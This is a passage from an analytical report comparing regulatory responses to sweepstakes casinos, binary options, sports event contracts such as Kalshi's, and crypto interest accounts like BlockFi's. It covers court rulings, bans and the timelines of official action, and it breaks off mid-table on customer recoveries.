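The industry asked for regulation once bans became likely. VGW told California's legislators that it wanted consumer protection rules and would gladly pay sales tax, which it cited as projected to reach $149 million a year, but said the state had no way to collect it on a digital product. The Social and Promotional Games Association, a trade group, complained that legislators had rushed the bill through without clear evidence of harm.

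The proposal had some precedent, since New York had licensed fantasy contests after its attorney general called them illegal. New Jersey's ban began as a bill to regulate sweepstakes casinos like other online casinos, before legislators amended it. But California's constitution bars the legislature from authorizing Nevada-style casinos and allows slot machines only on tribal land, so legislators there probably could not have given VGW the license it wanted without voter approval.

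California's tribes were divided over AB 831. The Kletsel Dehe Wintun Nation, the Big Lagoon Rancheria and the Sherwood Valley Band of Pomo Indians opposed the bill or asked for a delay. Two of the three had a direct interest in the outcome because they had formed partnerships with sweepstakes operators. The tribes that supported the bill also had a direct interest, because they earned revenue from casinos.

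Bans have failed in many states, often because legislators combined them with more controversial proposals. A Mississippi bill failed in 2025 after the House added sports betting, and a Virginia bill that would also have legalized online casinos failed in March 2026. Maryland's House passed two bills that year, but neither became law. Pennsylvania's bill expired without a hearing when the session ended on November 30, 2026, according to ReadWrite's *Pennsylvania's sweepstakes casino ban dies without a hearing* (2026). Regulators may still act against the product in states where a ban has failed, and those in Maryland and Pennsylvania have both sent cease-and-desist letters.

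Some operators are already trying new labels. In late 2025, one company launched Card Crush in California and New York, selling boxes of collectible cards that come with redeemable "Mystery Coins". Customers buy cards instead of a first currency, which is meant to avoid the dual-currency definition. This may not work, because California's wording also covers redeemable coins that come free with "a related product". *Is the Sweepstakes Gaming Model Still Commercially and Legally Viable* (Hoppe, 2026) advises companies that technical compliance with sweepstakes law is no longer enough nationally, because regulators increasingly ask whether the whole product is unlicensed gambling.

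### The four dates

For sweepstakes casinos, the dates are:

1. **Launch:** 2012, when VGW was already offering Chumba Casino in New York.
2. **First official action:** March 2025 at the latest, when New York's attorney general sent a cease-and-desist letter. Earlier exits from other states suggest that the true date may be earlier.
3. **First binding rule:** May 2025, when Montana enacted its ban, which took effect that October.
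4. **Settled regime in most of the market:** not yet reached. The ten states with bans have a little under 30 percent of the US population.

The outcome so far is a ban, which came about 13 years after launch but only about three years after the industry's revenue passed $3 billion. The fourth date in this case is not yet known. ReadWrite's *Wyoming council backs felony sweepstakes casino ban* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Wyoming's legislative leadership agreed to sponsor a bill that would make running a sweepstakes casino a felony.

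## Binary options: fixed-odds bets offered as investments

A binary option pays a fixed sum if a stated event happens and usually nothing if it does not. The event normally concerns a market price, such as whether a stock index will be higher at 4 p.m. than at 9:30 a.m. From about 2008, online brokers sold these contracts to the public as a simple way to trade shares, currencies and gold. The brokers called the bet an investment, which put them under financial law, whereas fantasy sports companies and sweepstakes casinos denied that their customers were gambling and hoped to avoid licensing altogether.

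### What the customer can expect to lose

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's securities regulator, worked through a typical contract in its *Product Intervention Analysis* (2018). The customer pays €100. If the index rises she receives €180, a profit of €80, and otherwise she loses her €100. A stock index has roughly an even chance of rising over a trading day, so her average result is:

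0.5 × €80 − 0.5 × €100 = −€10.

To break even, she would have to be right about 56 percent of the time. The average loss of 10 percent is smaller than on a pick'em contest, but some binary options expired within minutes, so customers could make many trades. A customer who won 11 of 20 trades would still be down €20, and the chance of being ahead after 20 trades would be about 25 percent. At one broker, the average client made between 100 and 200 trades in 2016. On the same terms, the chance of being ahead is about 14 percent after 100 trades and 5 percent after 200.

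Brokers could also offer contracts that customers usually won. In one example that ESMA took from a provider's prices, the contract had about an 88 percent chance of paying €111.70 on a €100 stake, but the customer still lost an average of €1.90 per trade.

The broker was usually the other party to the contract, so it kept the €100 whenever a customer lost. A bookmaker also profits when its customers lose, but few people think a bookmaker is advising them. The broker also set the prices, and AFM's *Prohibition of Binary Options* (2019), a decision by the Dutch financial regulator, points out that brokers had price histories and pricing systems that their customers lacked. ESMA believed that many brokers did not hedge by buying offsetting positions elsewhere, so their profits came directly from their customers' losses.

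### A bet in one country and an investment in another

Britain treated binary options as bets, and its Gambling Commission licensed the companies that sold them. But in May 2012, Cyprus's securities regulator announced that binary options were financial instruments and that sellers needed an investment license. The Malta Financial Services Authority adopted the same classification in a circular (MFSA, 2013) after the European Commission clarified that the EU's main directive on investment services covered binary options.

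In a 2015 notice, Malta's MFSA excluded from financial instruments any binary bet on an index that a company's own software generates at random, with no connection to a real asset. Two customers could therefore face identical odds and payouts, but only the one whose contract followed a real price would have bought a financial instrument.

Investment firms face strict rules, but the financial label gave brokers a major advantage called passporting. This EU system lets an investment firm authorized in one member state serve customers in all the others without another license. Gambling licenses carry no such right. A broker with one Cypriot license could sell across the EU and truthfully advertise itself as a regulated investment firm. Regulators in its customers' countries had limited power over it because the Cypriot regulator was its main supervisor.

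### From warnings to bans

American authorities objected to where the contracts were sold. US law generally requires options to trade on a registered exchange, but offshore brokers sold binary options directly to customers. In June 2013 the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission sued Banc de Binary, a broker with operations in Israel and Cyprus, and the firm later settled. Exchange-traded binary options, the forerunners of today's event contracts, stayed legal. A registered exchange matches traders, holds the money behind both sides of the contract and earns fees, so its income does not depend on customers losing.

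Many brokers ran their call centers from Israel. In March 2016 The Times of Israel published "The Wolves of Tel Aviv", an investigation into salespeople who used false names and kept customers from withdrawing their money. Israel stopped sales to its own residents that year but allowed sales abroad to continue. In October 2017 its parliament banned sales abroad too. The newspaper's reporting probably contributed to that ban, because the victims lived abroad and had little influence over Israeli politicians.

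EU regulators mostly began with warnings. The Dutch regulator, the AFM, warned in December 2013 that customers could lose their whole deposit quickly and had almost no chance of a long-term profit. It started preparing an advertising ban in February 2017, after Belgium and France had already restricted sales or advertising. The AFM later said that sales had risen rapidly across the EU in those years.

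ESMA gained the power to ban a product only in January 2018, when new EU investment rules took effect. This power, called product intervention, lets a financial regulator restrict or prohibit a product because of the harm it does, without proving that a particular seller broke a rule. ESMA asked for evidence on January 18, adopted a ban on retail sales on May 22 and brought it into force on July 2. That speed suggests that a lack of authority caused part of the earlier delay, although Belgium had acted alone.

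ESMA could impose its ban for only three months at a time. It renewed the ban three times, and in its December 2018 renewal decision it judged that sales would probably return if the ban lapsed. National regulators replaced ESMA's ban with permanent ones by July 2019.

The same EU rules moved oversight of binary options in Britain from the Gambling Commission to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) in January 2018. The FCA's permanent retail ban took effect on April 2, 2019. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) opened its consultation in August 2019, according to its *Public notice* (2021), and its ban began on May 3, 2021. ASIC (2022) extended the ban to 2031.

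### The evidence of losses

ESMA relied on figures that three brokers had reported to national regulators for periods between June 2015 and March 2017. Customers won about half their trades, but 74 to 85 percent of accounts lost money overall. ESMA cautioned that the brokers had certified these figures themselves and that nobody had independently checked them. A national regulator also collected data from ten providers for January to August 2017 and found that an average of 87 percent of accounts had lost money.

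The Australian figures are similar. The Market Online reported that ASIC's reviews in 2017 and 2019 found that about 80 percent of retail clients lost money. ASIC later obtained data from five licensed companies showing that 74 to 77 percent of active retail clients lost money in the 13 months before its ban. Brokers had little reason to exaggerate their customers' losses, so these percentages are more likely too low than too high.

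In Britain, the FCA estimated that its ban would save consumers up to £17 million a year. The Regulatory Policy Committee, which reviews such official estimates, explains that the underlying figure came from adding up the profits and losses that providers reported for their clients' accounts. It does not include outright fraud. LeapRate's *The permanent ban on the sale of binary options to retail consumers* cites an FCA figure of £87,410 a day lost to binary options scams in 2017, or about £32 million for the year. Fraud therefore appears to have cost British investors more than the legal product did, and a ban does little to deter sellers who already ignore the law. But the ban does give the public a simpler warning, since anyone offering them a binary option is breaking the rules.

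### Why regulators rejected milder measures

High loss rates alone do not explain the bans. ESMA restricted contracts for difference at the same time, which let customers bet on price movements with borrowed money, but it allowed providers to keep selling them. The restrictions included limits on borrowing, protection against losing more than the account held, and a warning giving the percentage of each provider's retail accounts that lost money (DLA Piper, 2018).

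A borrowing limit would have achieved little for binary options, because a customer cannot lose more than the stake. ESMA considered capping stakes or requiring contracts to last for a minimum time. It concluded that customers making smaller or slower bets would still lose on average, and that regulators would have to examine the details of every contract. Warnings could not change the odds either. ESMA conceded that insurance also costs customers more than they can expect to get back, but insurance protects them against a loss they would otherwise bear, and a short-term contract with a fixed payout is poorly suited to that.

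ESMA added two exemptions in September 2018, which show how much the conflict of interest mattered. One covered contracts that last at least 90 days, come with an approved prospectus, and leave the provider with no profit or loss beyond disclosed fees. The other covered contracts that always pay back at least what the customer put in. The FCA refused to exempt the 90-day contracts, arguing that customers would find them as hard to value as other binary options.

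ESMA's main argument would apply equally to a lottery ticket or a bet with a bookmaker. Both lose the buyer money on average and are useless for hedging, yet European governments license them. ESMA could treat these features as decisive defects in a binary option because the law classified it as an investment. That classification had let brokers sell throughout the EU, but it also held their product to a standard it could not meet. The clearest comparison is Britain, where companies could lawfully sell binary options under a gambling license. Within 15 months of the product's transfer to the financial regulator, they could no longer sell it to the public.

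### Where the sellers went

Mondaq reported that ESMA, responding to an inquiry from Cyprus, said its measures applied to firms authorized in the European Economic Area wherever their customers lived. A Cypriot broker therefore could not avoid the measures by selling outside Europe. Brokers licensed elsewhere were harder to regulate, and in 2018 DLA Piper noted continuing concern about non-EU firms selling to Europeans.

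Australia's regulator, ASIC, put client losses at A$490 million in 2018 but only A$6.7 million in 2019, after it had warned license holders about serving customers abroad, according to The Market Online. The fall of nearly 99 percent suggests that most of the losing customers lived outside Australia, and that brokers were using Australian licenses much as others had used Cypriot ones. The figures do not show how many of those brokers had left Europe, or where they went afterwards.

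Regulators also tried to stop companies from selling the same contract under another name. The Dutch ban covers "digital", "one-touch" and "all-or-nothing" options, among others, as well as combinations of several binary options, and prohibits deliberate circumvention. Australia's ban has a wider gap because it doesn't cover wholesale clients, a category meant for wealthier or more experienced investors. Steves reports in *ASIC celebrates retail ban on binary options* that 68 percent of these clients lost money. No comparable figures exist for how many retail customers switched to contracts for difference, which brokers could still sell them.

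### Whether the bans reach event contracts

An event contract has the same payoff as a binary option, and ESMA had already refused to treat exchange-traded binary options differently. When brokers asked for an exemption in 2018, ESMA replied that customers would still lose on average. Its definition covers a binary option "irrespective of whether it is traded on a trading venue".

On July 3, 2026, in *On the application of the national product intervention measures on binary options*, ESMA applied the bans to event contracts that count as financial instruments. It said the commercial name was "irrelevant" and that paying customers interest on their money would not exempt a contract. The contract's subject does matter, because EU law lists the subjects that make such a contract a derivative, including interest rates, commodities and official economic statistics. A contract on next month's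 inflation rate would therefore normally fall under the retail ban, while one on a football game may be a bet under national gambling law. Tupikova (2026), in *ESMA Finds Prediction Markets Rife With Inside Trading and Unauthorised in EU*, reported in September that the largest platforms held no EU authorization.

Britain makes a similar distinction. According to HM Treasury (2026), the FCA's chief executive told a minister in April that the financial products on prediction markets were binary options and remained under the permanent ban. Brad Enright of the Gambling Commission wrote in February that prediction markets on other events resembled betting exchanges, which have operated in Britain since 2000 and need a gambling license. A British company can therefore get a license to offer election contracts to the public, but not contracts on the closing level of a stock index.

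SBC News' *Prediction markets look to UK as FCA reviews future of binary options* (2026) reported in September that the FCA could review its ban on binary options. According to Unchained, the FCA had asked in a discussion paper whether rules for speculative products should depend on their risks and returns rather than their labels. That would be a more functional test, but it could lead to looser rules.

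Australia's order applies only to contracts sold "over the counter", meaning directly by a provider and not on an exchange, according to ASIC's *Explanatory Statement* (2021). An exchange would still need a market license, and ASIC has discouraged applicants. Tupikova's *ASIC Doubts Retail Prediction Markets Are in the Public Interest* (2026) reported in November that ASIC thought event contracts had all the features of a bet and was not convinced that licensing a retail market would serve the public.

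### The four dates

For binary options, the dates are:

1. **Launch:** about 2008, when online brokers began selling the contracts widely. The date is approximate.
2. **First official action:** May 2012 at the latest, when Cyprus classified binary options as financial instruments.
3. **First binding rule:** also May 2012, because the Cypriot decision required sellers to obtain a license. The EU-wide ban came six years later.
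4. **Settled regime in most of the market:** July 2019, when permanent national bans had replaced ESMA's temporary one. Australia followed in 2021, and the United States still allows exchange-traded versions.

Regulators banned retail sales after brokers had operated under licenses for several years. The lags from launch are about four, four and eleven years.

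## Prediction markets: sports bets offered as federal derivatives

Kalshi runs an exchange for event contracts, which descend from the exchange-traded binary options that stayed legal in the United States. Its customers can trade on elections, film revenues and the weather, but over 90 percent of its trades in 2025 concerned sports, according to the federal appeals court ruling in *KalshiEX, LLC v. Assad* (9th Cir. 2026). Kalshi has advertised itself as "the first app for legal sports betting in all 50 states", but in court it argues that its sports contracts are swaps, a type of financial derivative, and that state gambling regulators therefore have no authority over them. The CFTC, the federal derivatives regulator, agrees and has sued several states that disagree.

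### The same wager in two forms

A contract on a football game pays $1 if the named team wins and nothing if it loses. Traders set the price, which works roughly as an estimate of the team's chances. For an even matchup, one customer might pay 50 cents for the "yes" side and another 50 cents for the "no" side. Suppose that the exchange adds a fee of 2 cents per contract. A sportsbook would typically ask for $110 to win $100 on the same game. A customer with $110 to spend would face these terms:

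| | Sportsbook bet | 211 event contracts at 52 cents |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $110.00 | $109.72 |
| Profit if the team wins | $100.00 | $101.28 |
| Average result at even odds | −$5.00 | −$4.22 |
| Win rate needed to break even | 52.4% | 52.0% |

She can also sell the contracts early. If her team leads at halftime and the price rises to 75 cents, she can take a profit whatever happens later. Many sportsbooks similarly let customers cash out a bet during the game, though the sportsbook sets the price.

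Kalshi and a binary options broker differ more in their own roles than in the position of their customers. Kalshi argues that it does not take the other side of trades, set odds or profit when customers lose, whereas a binary options broker usually did all three. But the Ninth Circuit called Kalshi's claim "tenuous" because an affiliate, Kalshi Trading, trades heavily on the exchange. Kalshi removed its references to the affiliate from a web page about trading partners shortly after Nevada filed its brief. The judges added that who takes the other side of a trade does not affect whether the customer is betting.

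Kalshi's range of contracts also resembles a sportsbook's. In her dissent from the Third Circuit's decision in *KalshiEX, LLC v. Flaherty* (2026), Judge Jane Roth wrote that Kalshi's page for a game between Carolina and Tampa Bay would have let her trade on the winner, the margin, the combined score, or whether one receiver would score a touchdown. Customers can also link several predictions, as in a parlay. *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* (Gayed, 2026) cites CFTC figures showing about $6 billion of trading in sports contracts across 1.55 million accounts in December 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* reports that some analysts expect more than $1 trillion in annual trading by 2030.

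### How a bet could be a swap

In an ordinary swap, two parties exchange payments to reduce a risk. A company with a variable-rate loan might agree to pay a bank a fixed rate, and in return the bank covers the variable rate. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which put swaps under the CFTC and defined them broadly. One part of the definition covers contracts whose payments depend on "an event or contingency associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence".

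Kalshi argues that a contract on the result of a game is a swap because the result has financial consequences for sponsors, broadcasters and host cities. Federal law gives the CFTC "exclusive jurisdiction" over swaps traded on registered exchanges, so Kalshi concludes that state gambling law cannot apply to these contracts.

The CFTC was familiar with this type of contract. It has used the term "event contract" since at least 2008 for derivatives that often have a binary payoff, according to a footnote in its *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026). The North American Derivatives Exchange (Nadex), which sold binary options to the American public for years, has also offered sports contracts. It now operates as part of Crypto.com, and in 2025 it asked a court to protect those contracts from Nevada.

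Congress also included a "special rule" in Dodd-Frank that lets the CFTC prohibit event contracts on terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or unlawful activity if it finds them contrary to the public interest. In 2011 the agency went further with Rule 40.11, which barred exchanges from listing contracts that involve, relate to or reference gaming. Both sides can cite the special rule. It suggests that Congress distrusted gaming contracts but also thought some of them might qualify as swaps, since otherwise the CFTC would not have needed a power to prohibit them.

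### From elections to sports

The CFTC approved Kalshi as an exchange in 2020, after a nine-month review. In 2023 Kalshi proposed contracts on which party would control Congress, and the agency prohibited them, partly because it said they involved gaming. Kalshi sued and won in federal court in September 2024, and an appeals court then refused to put the decision on hold.

To win that case, Kalshi had to explain why an election was not gaming, so it contrasted elections with sports. It told the appeals court in its brief that a contract on a sporting event was the "classic example" of gaming, and that "Congress did not want sports betting to be conducted on derivatives markets". Two years later, the Ninth Circuit quoted this passage against Kalshi and attributed the company's change of position to its new business strategy.

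A competitor of Kalshi listed the first sports contracts in December 2024. Kalshi followed in January 2025, certifying to the CFTC that its contracts complied with federal law. Nevada and New Jersey sent Kalshi cease-and-desist orders in March, and it sued both states that month. According to the law firm Paul Weiss, prediction market companies had filed similar suits against 11 states by April 2026.

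Trial judges have disagreed. Kalshi won early orders in Nevada and New Jersey, but a Maryland judge denied its request for one in August 2025. The Nevada court dissolved its order that November after concluding that a game is an event but its result is only an outcome. In 2026, judges in Tennessee and Arizona ruled for Kalshi, while judges in Ohio and New York ruled against it.

### The Third Circuit accepts the label

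The federal appeals courts that took up these cases each cover a group of states, and one court's rulings do not bind the others. The Third Circuit, which includes New Jersey, ruled first. On April 6, 2026, it voted two to one to uphold the order that stopped New Jersey from enforcing its gambling laws against Kalshi's sports contracts.

Judge David Porter's majority opinion relies mainly on the text of the statute. The definition of a swap requires only that an event be "associated with" a potential economic consequence, and a game's result affects sponsors, advertisers and television networks. New Jersey had described the dispute as being about sports gambling, which states traditionally regulate, but Porter saw it as being about trading on federally registered exchanges, and reasoned that Congress had regulated this field so fully that it left no room for state law. He also found that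 a New Jersey ban would directly conflict with federal law, because Congress created the CFTC in 1974 to replace a patchwork of state rules and the ban would bring the patchwork back.

New Jersey objected that on this reading even bingo and ping-pong bets would become swaps. Porter called such scenarios far-fetched and replied that federal agencies have the power to narrow the definition. He thereby conceded much of New Jersey's point, because he relied on an agency to exclude bets that the statute, as he reads it, seems to include. The ruling was also preliminary, so Kalshi had to show only a "reasonable" chance of winning, which in the Third Circuit can be less than 50 percent.

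Roth conceded that the contracts "fit comfortably" within the plain words of the definition, but she declined to decide whether they were swaps. She dissented on preemption. Courts normally presume that Congress has not displaced a traditional state power unless it clearly meant to, and Roth saw no such intention in a law about Wall Street. The statute also preserves some state authority, which she thought inconsistent with federal law taking over the whole field. She also saw no unavoidable conflict between state and federal rules. At the hearing, New Jersey's lawyer had said that another company, Sporttrade, offered event contracts in the state while following both.

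Roth also pointed out that Rule 40.11 was still in force. She argued that if federal law already prohibited gaming contracts, a state could hardly obstruct it by prohibiting them too, and that the CFTC's failure to enforce its rule did not make the contracts legal. She quoted Senator Blanche Lincoln, who told the Senate in 2010 that the special rule should stop contracts on events like the Super Bowl because people would use them "solely for gambling". Lincoln's later conduct complicates this evidence, because the court's list of lawyers shows that she had joined other former members of Congress in a brief supporting Kalshi.

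### Other appeals courts reject it

The Ninth Circuit, which covers Nevada and much of the West, ruled unanimously for Nevada on August 28, 2026. It agreed with Kalshi that federal law displaces state regulation of genuine swaps on registered exchanges. The case therefore depended on whether Kalshi's sports contracts were genuine swaps, which Judge Ryan Nelson assessed by looking at how they function. A customer can bet at Caesars that the Las Vegas Raiders will win by more than 7.5 points, or buy a Kalshi contract that pays on the same condition. Nelson concluded that both were bets.

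He supported this with a narrower reading of the definition. He argued that people do not ordinarily call a team's victory an "event", and that an event is "associated with" an economic consequence only if the connection is inherent, since almost anything has some economic effect eventually.

Nelson's most persuasive argument is that Kalshi's reading would mean millions of customers of state-licensed sportsbooks are breaking federal law. Dodd-Frank makes it unlawful for ordinary people to enter into swaps outside a registered exchange, and if a contract on the Raiders is a swap, so is the matching bet at Caesars. Kalshi has no obvious way to avoid this result, because the definition of a swap does not distinguish a bet with a bookmaker from a trade on an exchange. Nelson also imagined Kalshi certifying a life insurance policy as a swap, since a death is an event with financial consequences.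 He doubted that the CFTC's failure to remove it would stop the 50 states from regulating it as insurance.

The court's second reason was that Rule 40.11 prohibited the contracts whether or not they were swaps. Judge Kenneth Lee emphasized this point in a separate opinion. He largely agreed with Nelson's reading of the definition but worried that the special rule appears to let the CFTC choose whether to ban gaming contracts. He saw no need to resolve the question while Rule 40.11 remained in place.

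The Fourth Circuit sided with Maryland against Kalshi on November 17, by two votes to one, after another appeals court had already ruled against the company. Kalshi responded that the decision showed there was "no unified coherent legal argument against prediction markets", according to a Reuters report, *Kalshi loses bid to prevent Maryland from policing prediction market* (Raymond, 2026). The company had some basis for saying so, because the two judges in the majority agreed on the result for different reasons, according to *Fourth Circuit Refuses Kalshi Injunction Against Maryland* (Tupikova, 2026). Still, three of the four appeals courts that had ruled refused to let the federal label block state law.

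### The regulator changes sides

In 2024 the CFTC fought Kalshi in court over election contracts and proposed a rule that would have banned gaming contracts as a category. As late as September 2025, its staff advised exchanges to plan for state lawsuits, including how they would close out customers' positions. The agency withdrew both the proposal and the staff advisory in February 2026, and its new chairman, Michael Selig, called the proposal a "frolic into merit regulation", according to Markets Media's *CFTC Withdraws Event Contracts Rule Proposal* (2026).

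The CFTC then began defending the exchanges. It filed a brief with the Ninth Circuit that same month, and on April 2 it sued Arizona, Connecticut and Illinois to stop them from applying gambling law to event contracts. In late October it sued Utah. The law professor Vladeck (2026) recounts in *262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess* that a day later, Utah prosecutors charged Kalshi and its two co-founders with felonies.

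Unlike the gambling products in the earlier cases, prediction markets have an American regulator, the CFTC, that is willing to sue on their behalf. The closest parallel is the Cypriot license that let binary options brokers sell across Europe, but ESMA eventually gained the power to overrule the Cypriot regulator. In the United States, only Congress or the courts can overrule the CFTC on this question. However, the CFTC reversed its own position within two years under the same statute, and a future chairman could reverse it again.

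The CFTC has also been pressing exchanges to ease geographic restrictions, according to The Defiant's *Kalshi Loses Maryland Sports-Betting Appeal in Split Ruling* (2026). The Ninth Circuit thought Kalshi could obey Nevada by blocking customers there, and saw no evidence that the CFTC would punish it for doing so. If the CFTC insists on nationwide access, Kalshi will have a better argument in court that it cannot obey both governments.

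### The rules of November and December 2026

The CFTC has since begun writing rules for the industry it defends. On November 23 it finalized a reporting rule for event contracts that both sides have paid for in full. From January 29, 2027, exchanges must collect data on traders' identities and report these trades much as they report futures (Tupikova, 2026, *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*). On December 3 the agency proposed restricting credit card funding, displays of bookmaker-style odds, and advertising practices including undisclosed payments to influencers and bonuses that promise "risk-free" trading. State gambling regulators have similar concerns about sportsbooks.

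The more important rule came on December 4. It replaces the automatic ban in Rule 40.11 with a two-step test. The CFTC first decides whether a contract involves gaming or another listed activity, which now means that an event in that activity determines the payout. If so, the agency may review the contract and prohibit it as contrary to the public interest. The rule takes effect 60 days after official publication.

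The CFTC's June proposal would count sports contracts as gaming, according to the law firm Freshfields. The agency's position is thus that a contract can be both gaming and a swap. Davis Wright Tremaine's *CFTC Issues Prediction Market Notice of Proposed Rulemaking on Public Interest Determinations* (2026) found that the proposal could still allow many sports contracts, and that the agency was most concerned about those that are easy to manipulate.

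Kalshi was only half right when it dismissed its Ninth Circuit defeat as the product of a regulation that the CFTC was rewriting. The new rule removes the court's second reason and the one that Judge Lee found decisive. It does not affect the holding that sports bets are not swaps, and an agency cannot expand a statute by amending its own regulations.

### The four dates and the Supreme Court

For sports event contracts, the dates are:

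1. **Launch:** December 2024, when a competitor of Kalshi listed the first ones.
2. **First official action:** March 2025 at the latest, when Nevada and New Jersey sent cease-and-desist orders.
3. **First binding ruling:** April 2025, when a federal court in Nevada temporarily protected Kalshi from the state. Rule 40.11 had been binding on exchanges since 2011, but the CFTC never enforced it against sports contracts.
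4. **Settled regime in most of the market:** not yet reached.

The first two lags are about three and four months. The case is censored, meaning its outcome is not yet known, and the US Supreme Court could decide it. New Jersey asked the Court on September 2, 2026 to review the Third Circuit's decision. In October, Ohio and 38 other states, the District of Columbia, the National Football League and the Cabazon Band, a Native American tribe, supported the request (Tupikova (2026), in *39 States, the Cabazon Band and the NFL Ask the Supreme Court*). Two associations of gaming regulators complained that state law applied to a contract in one place but not to the same contract in another. In early November, three petitions from two of the appeals cases were pending.

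If the Court accepts Kalshi's whole argument, Kalshi will operate under a license, but from the regulator it chose. Sportsbooks would then have a strong incentive to become exchanges too. The Court would also have to explain why ordinary sportsbook bets are not illegal swaps.

If the Court decides that sports results cannot be the basis for a swap, the old gambling laws will apply again. Kalshi would need a sportsbook license in the 39 states that allow sports betting and would have to stop selling sports contracts in the other 11. For most of the market, the outcome would then count as licensing. Contracts on interest rates or the weather would remain under federal law, and courts would still have to decide the status of election contracts.

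The Court could instead follow Judge Roth and hold that state gambling law applies even if the contracts are swaps. The result for sports contracts would be much the same, but states could then try to regulate contracts on other subjects as gambling, which would threaten more of the industry.

The justices could also decline the case, or return it to the lower courts to consider the December rule. Kalshi would then keep its protection in New Jersey and face state enforcement in Nevada and Maryland, and the final outcome would remain unknown. Congress could end the dispute at any point by amending the definition of a swap, since *Murphy* left it free to regulate sports betting directly.

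## Crypto lending: deposits and securities offered as interest accounts

BlockFi, Celsius and several competitors accepted customers' digital coins, paid interest on them and promised to return them on request. To customers this looked much like a savings account. BlockFi sold an "interest account", and Celsius told its customers to "unbank yourself". In the United States, a bank that takes deposits needs a charter and normally carries federal deposit insurance, and a company that borrows from the general public normally has to register the offer with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and disclose its finances. These lenders neither obtained bank charters nor registered their offers with the SEC.

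### Where the coins went

The New Jersey Bureau of Securities' *Consent Order* (2022), which settled the state's case against BlockFi, describes how the company's interest accounts worked. Suppose that in November 2021 a customer owned 10,000 Tether, a stablecoin (a digital coin designed to hold a steady value, usually $1). She sent the coins to BlockFi Trading, which passed them to its sister company, BlockFi Lending. BlockFi Lending then owned the coins outright, and she had only a promise of repayment.

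BlockFi pooled her coins with those of other customers and lent part of the pool to institutions. Trading firms borrowed coins to exploit price gaps between markets or to bet on falling prices, and were willing to pay high rates. BlockFi paid 9.5 percent on Tether that month, so she would earn about $950 a year on $10,000. If a borrower paid 12 percent on the same coins, BlockFi would keep the $250 difference.

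BlockFi's customers could ask for their coins back at any time, but its terms let it lend, sell or invest the coins without keeping "a like amount" in reserve. Banks also lend out most of their deposits, but deposit insurance repays most customers in full when a bank fails. BlockFi's customers had no such protection and depended on its borrowers repaying their loans.

BlockFi said on its website that its institutional loans were "typically" over-collateralized, meaning that borrowers had pledged assets worth more than the loan. Only 24 percent of the loans it made in 2019 were, and about 16 or 17 percent of those it made in 2020 and early 2021. BlockFi had planned to demand more collateral, but large borrowers often refused. A company registered with the SEC would have had to describe this risk in a formal disclosure document.

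### The Howey and Reves tests

US securities law covers "investment contracts" and most "notes", and the Supreme Court has a test for each. The test for investment contracts comes from *SEC v. W. J. Howey Co.* (1946). A Florida company sold strips of an orange grove along with a contract to tend the trees and sell the fruit, and said it was selling land and services. The Court found an investment contract, which exists when people put money into a common enterprise and expect profits from the efforts of others.

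A BlockFi account fits this closely. Customers gave BlockFi coins with a market value, and BlockFi pooled them. At launch it advertised "an industry-leading 6.2%" yield. BlockFi had full discretion over how to earn that yield, and customers did none of the work.

*Reves v. Ernst & Young* (1990) concerned an even more similar product. A farmers' cooperative had sold the public notes that were repayable on demand and paid a higher rate than local banks. It then went bankrupt. The Court held that a note is presumptively a security unless it strongly resembles a familiar kind that is not, such as a home mortgage. Judges consider four factors:

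1. **Motives.** BlockFi wanted money for its general business, and its customers wanted interest.
2. **Distribution.** BlockFi sold accounts to the general public, and by December 2021 it had about 572,000 account holders.
3. **Public expectations.** BlockFi promoted the account as a way for ordinary investors to build wealth.
4. **Other protections.** No deposit insurance or banking supervision reduced the customers' risk.

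The SEC concluded that the account was a security under both tests, as the law firm Seward & Kissel explains. An ordinary bank deposit would also satisfy much of *Reves*, so the fourth factor matters. In 1982 the Supreme Court held that a bank's certificate of deposit was not a security, largely because banking law already protected the holder. BlockFi could not use that argument because it had stayed outside banking law, which made it easier for the SEC to classify its account as a security.

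### Orders before the collapse

BlockFi launched its interest accounts in March 2019. New Jersey residents held about $3.9 million in them at the end of that year and $110.6 million a year later. On January 7, 2021, a group of state securities regulators began telling BlockFi that it might be selling securities unlawfully. New Jersey issued a cease-and-desist order on July 19. Alabama, Texas and Vermont started proceedings three days later, and Kentucky and Washington had done the same by late September. The New Jersey Office of the Attorney General's *New Jersey Bureau of Securities Orders Cryptocurrency Company ‘BlockFi’ to Stop Offering* (2021) reported that the accounts had raised at least $14.7 billion worldwide.

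In September 2021, New Jersey also ordered Celsius to stop. That month Coinbase, the largest US crypto exchange, disclosed that SEC staff had threatened to sue if it launched Lend, which would have paid 4 percent interest on the stablecoin USDC. Coinbase complained that the staff had cited *Howey* and *Reves* but would not explain how they applied. It dropped Lend within weeks, before any customer had used it.

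On February 14, 2022, BlockFi settled and agreed to pay $50 million to the SEC and up to $50 million to the states, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC's *BlockFi Agrees to Pay $100 Million in Penalties and Pursue Registration* (2022) called the case the first of its kind. BlockFi also agreed to stop opening accounts for Americans and to stop taking new money from those who already had one. The SEC invited it to register a replacement product, which gave BlockFi a way to become licensed.

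Officials acted before any of the large lenders had failed, because the product had grown quickly and resembled things they already regulated. This is evidence against the common claim that regulators wait for a disaster. The orders limited how many more people could lose money, but did little for those who had already deposited. The settlement let existing BlockFi customers leave their coins where they were. Celsius stopped taking new deposits from most ordinary Americans only in April 2022, and it kept the coins it already had.

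### Who got their money back

Coin prices fell sharply in May and June 2022, and a large hedge fund, Three Arrows Capital, defaulted on its loans. Celsius froze withdrawals on June 12 and filed for bankruptcy a month later, owing its customers about $4.7 billion. BlockFi survived the summer with a credit line from the exchange FTX, then filed for bankruptcy in November after FTX collapsed.

Genesis, a lender to institutions, froze withdrawals that same month. About 340,000 customers of the exchange Gemini had lent it coins through a program called Gemini Earn. Gemini took a fee, and Genesis lent the coins out again. Genesis owed these customers about $900 million. The SEC sued both companies in January 2023, so in this case it did act only after the failure. In March 2024 a federal judge refused to dismiss the suit, finding that the SEC had plausibly alleged a security under both *Howey*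 and *Reves*. Genesis settled for $21 million.

Customers of the three programs had bought similar products, but their recoveries differed widely:

| | Share of claim recovered | How the claim was valued |
|---|---|---|
| Celsius | roughly 60 to 65 percent | dollars, at July 2022 prices |
| BlockFi | 100 percent | dollars, at November 2022 prices |
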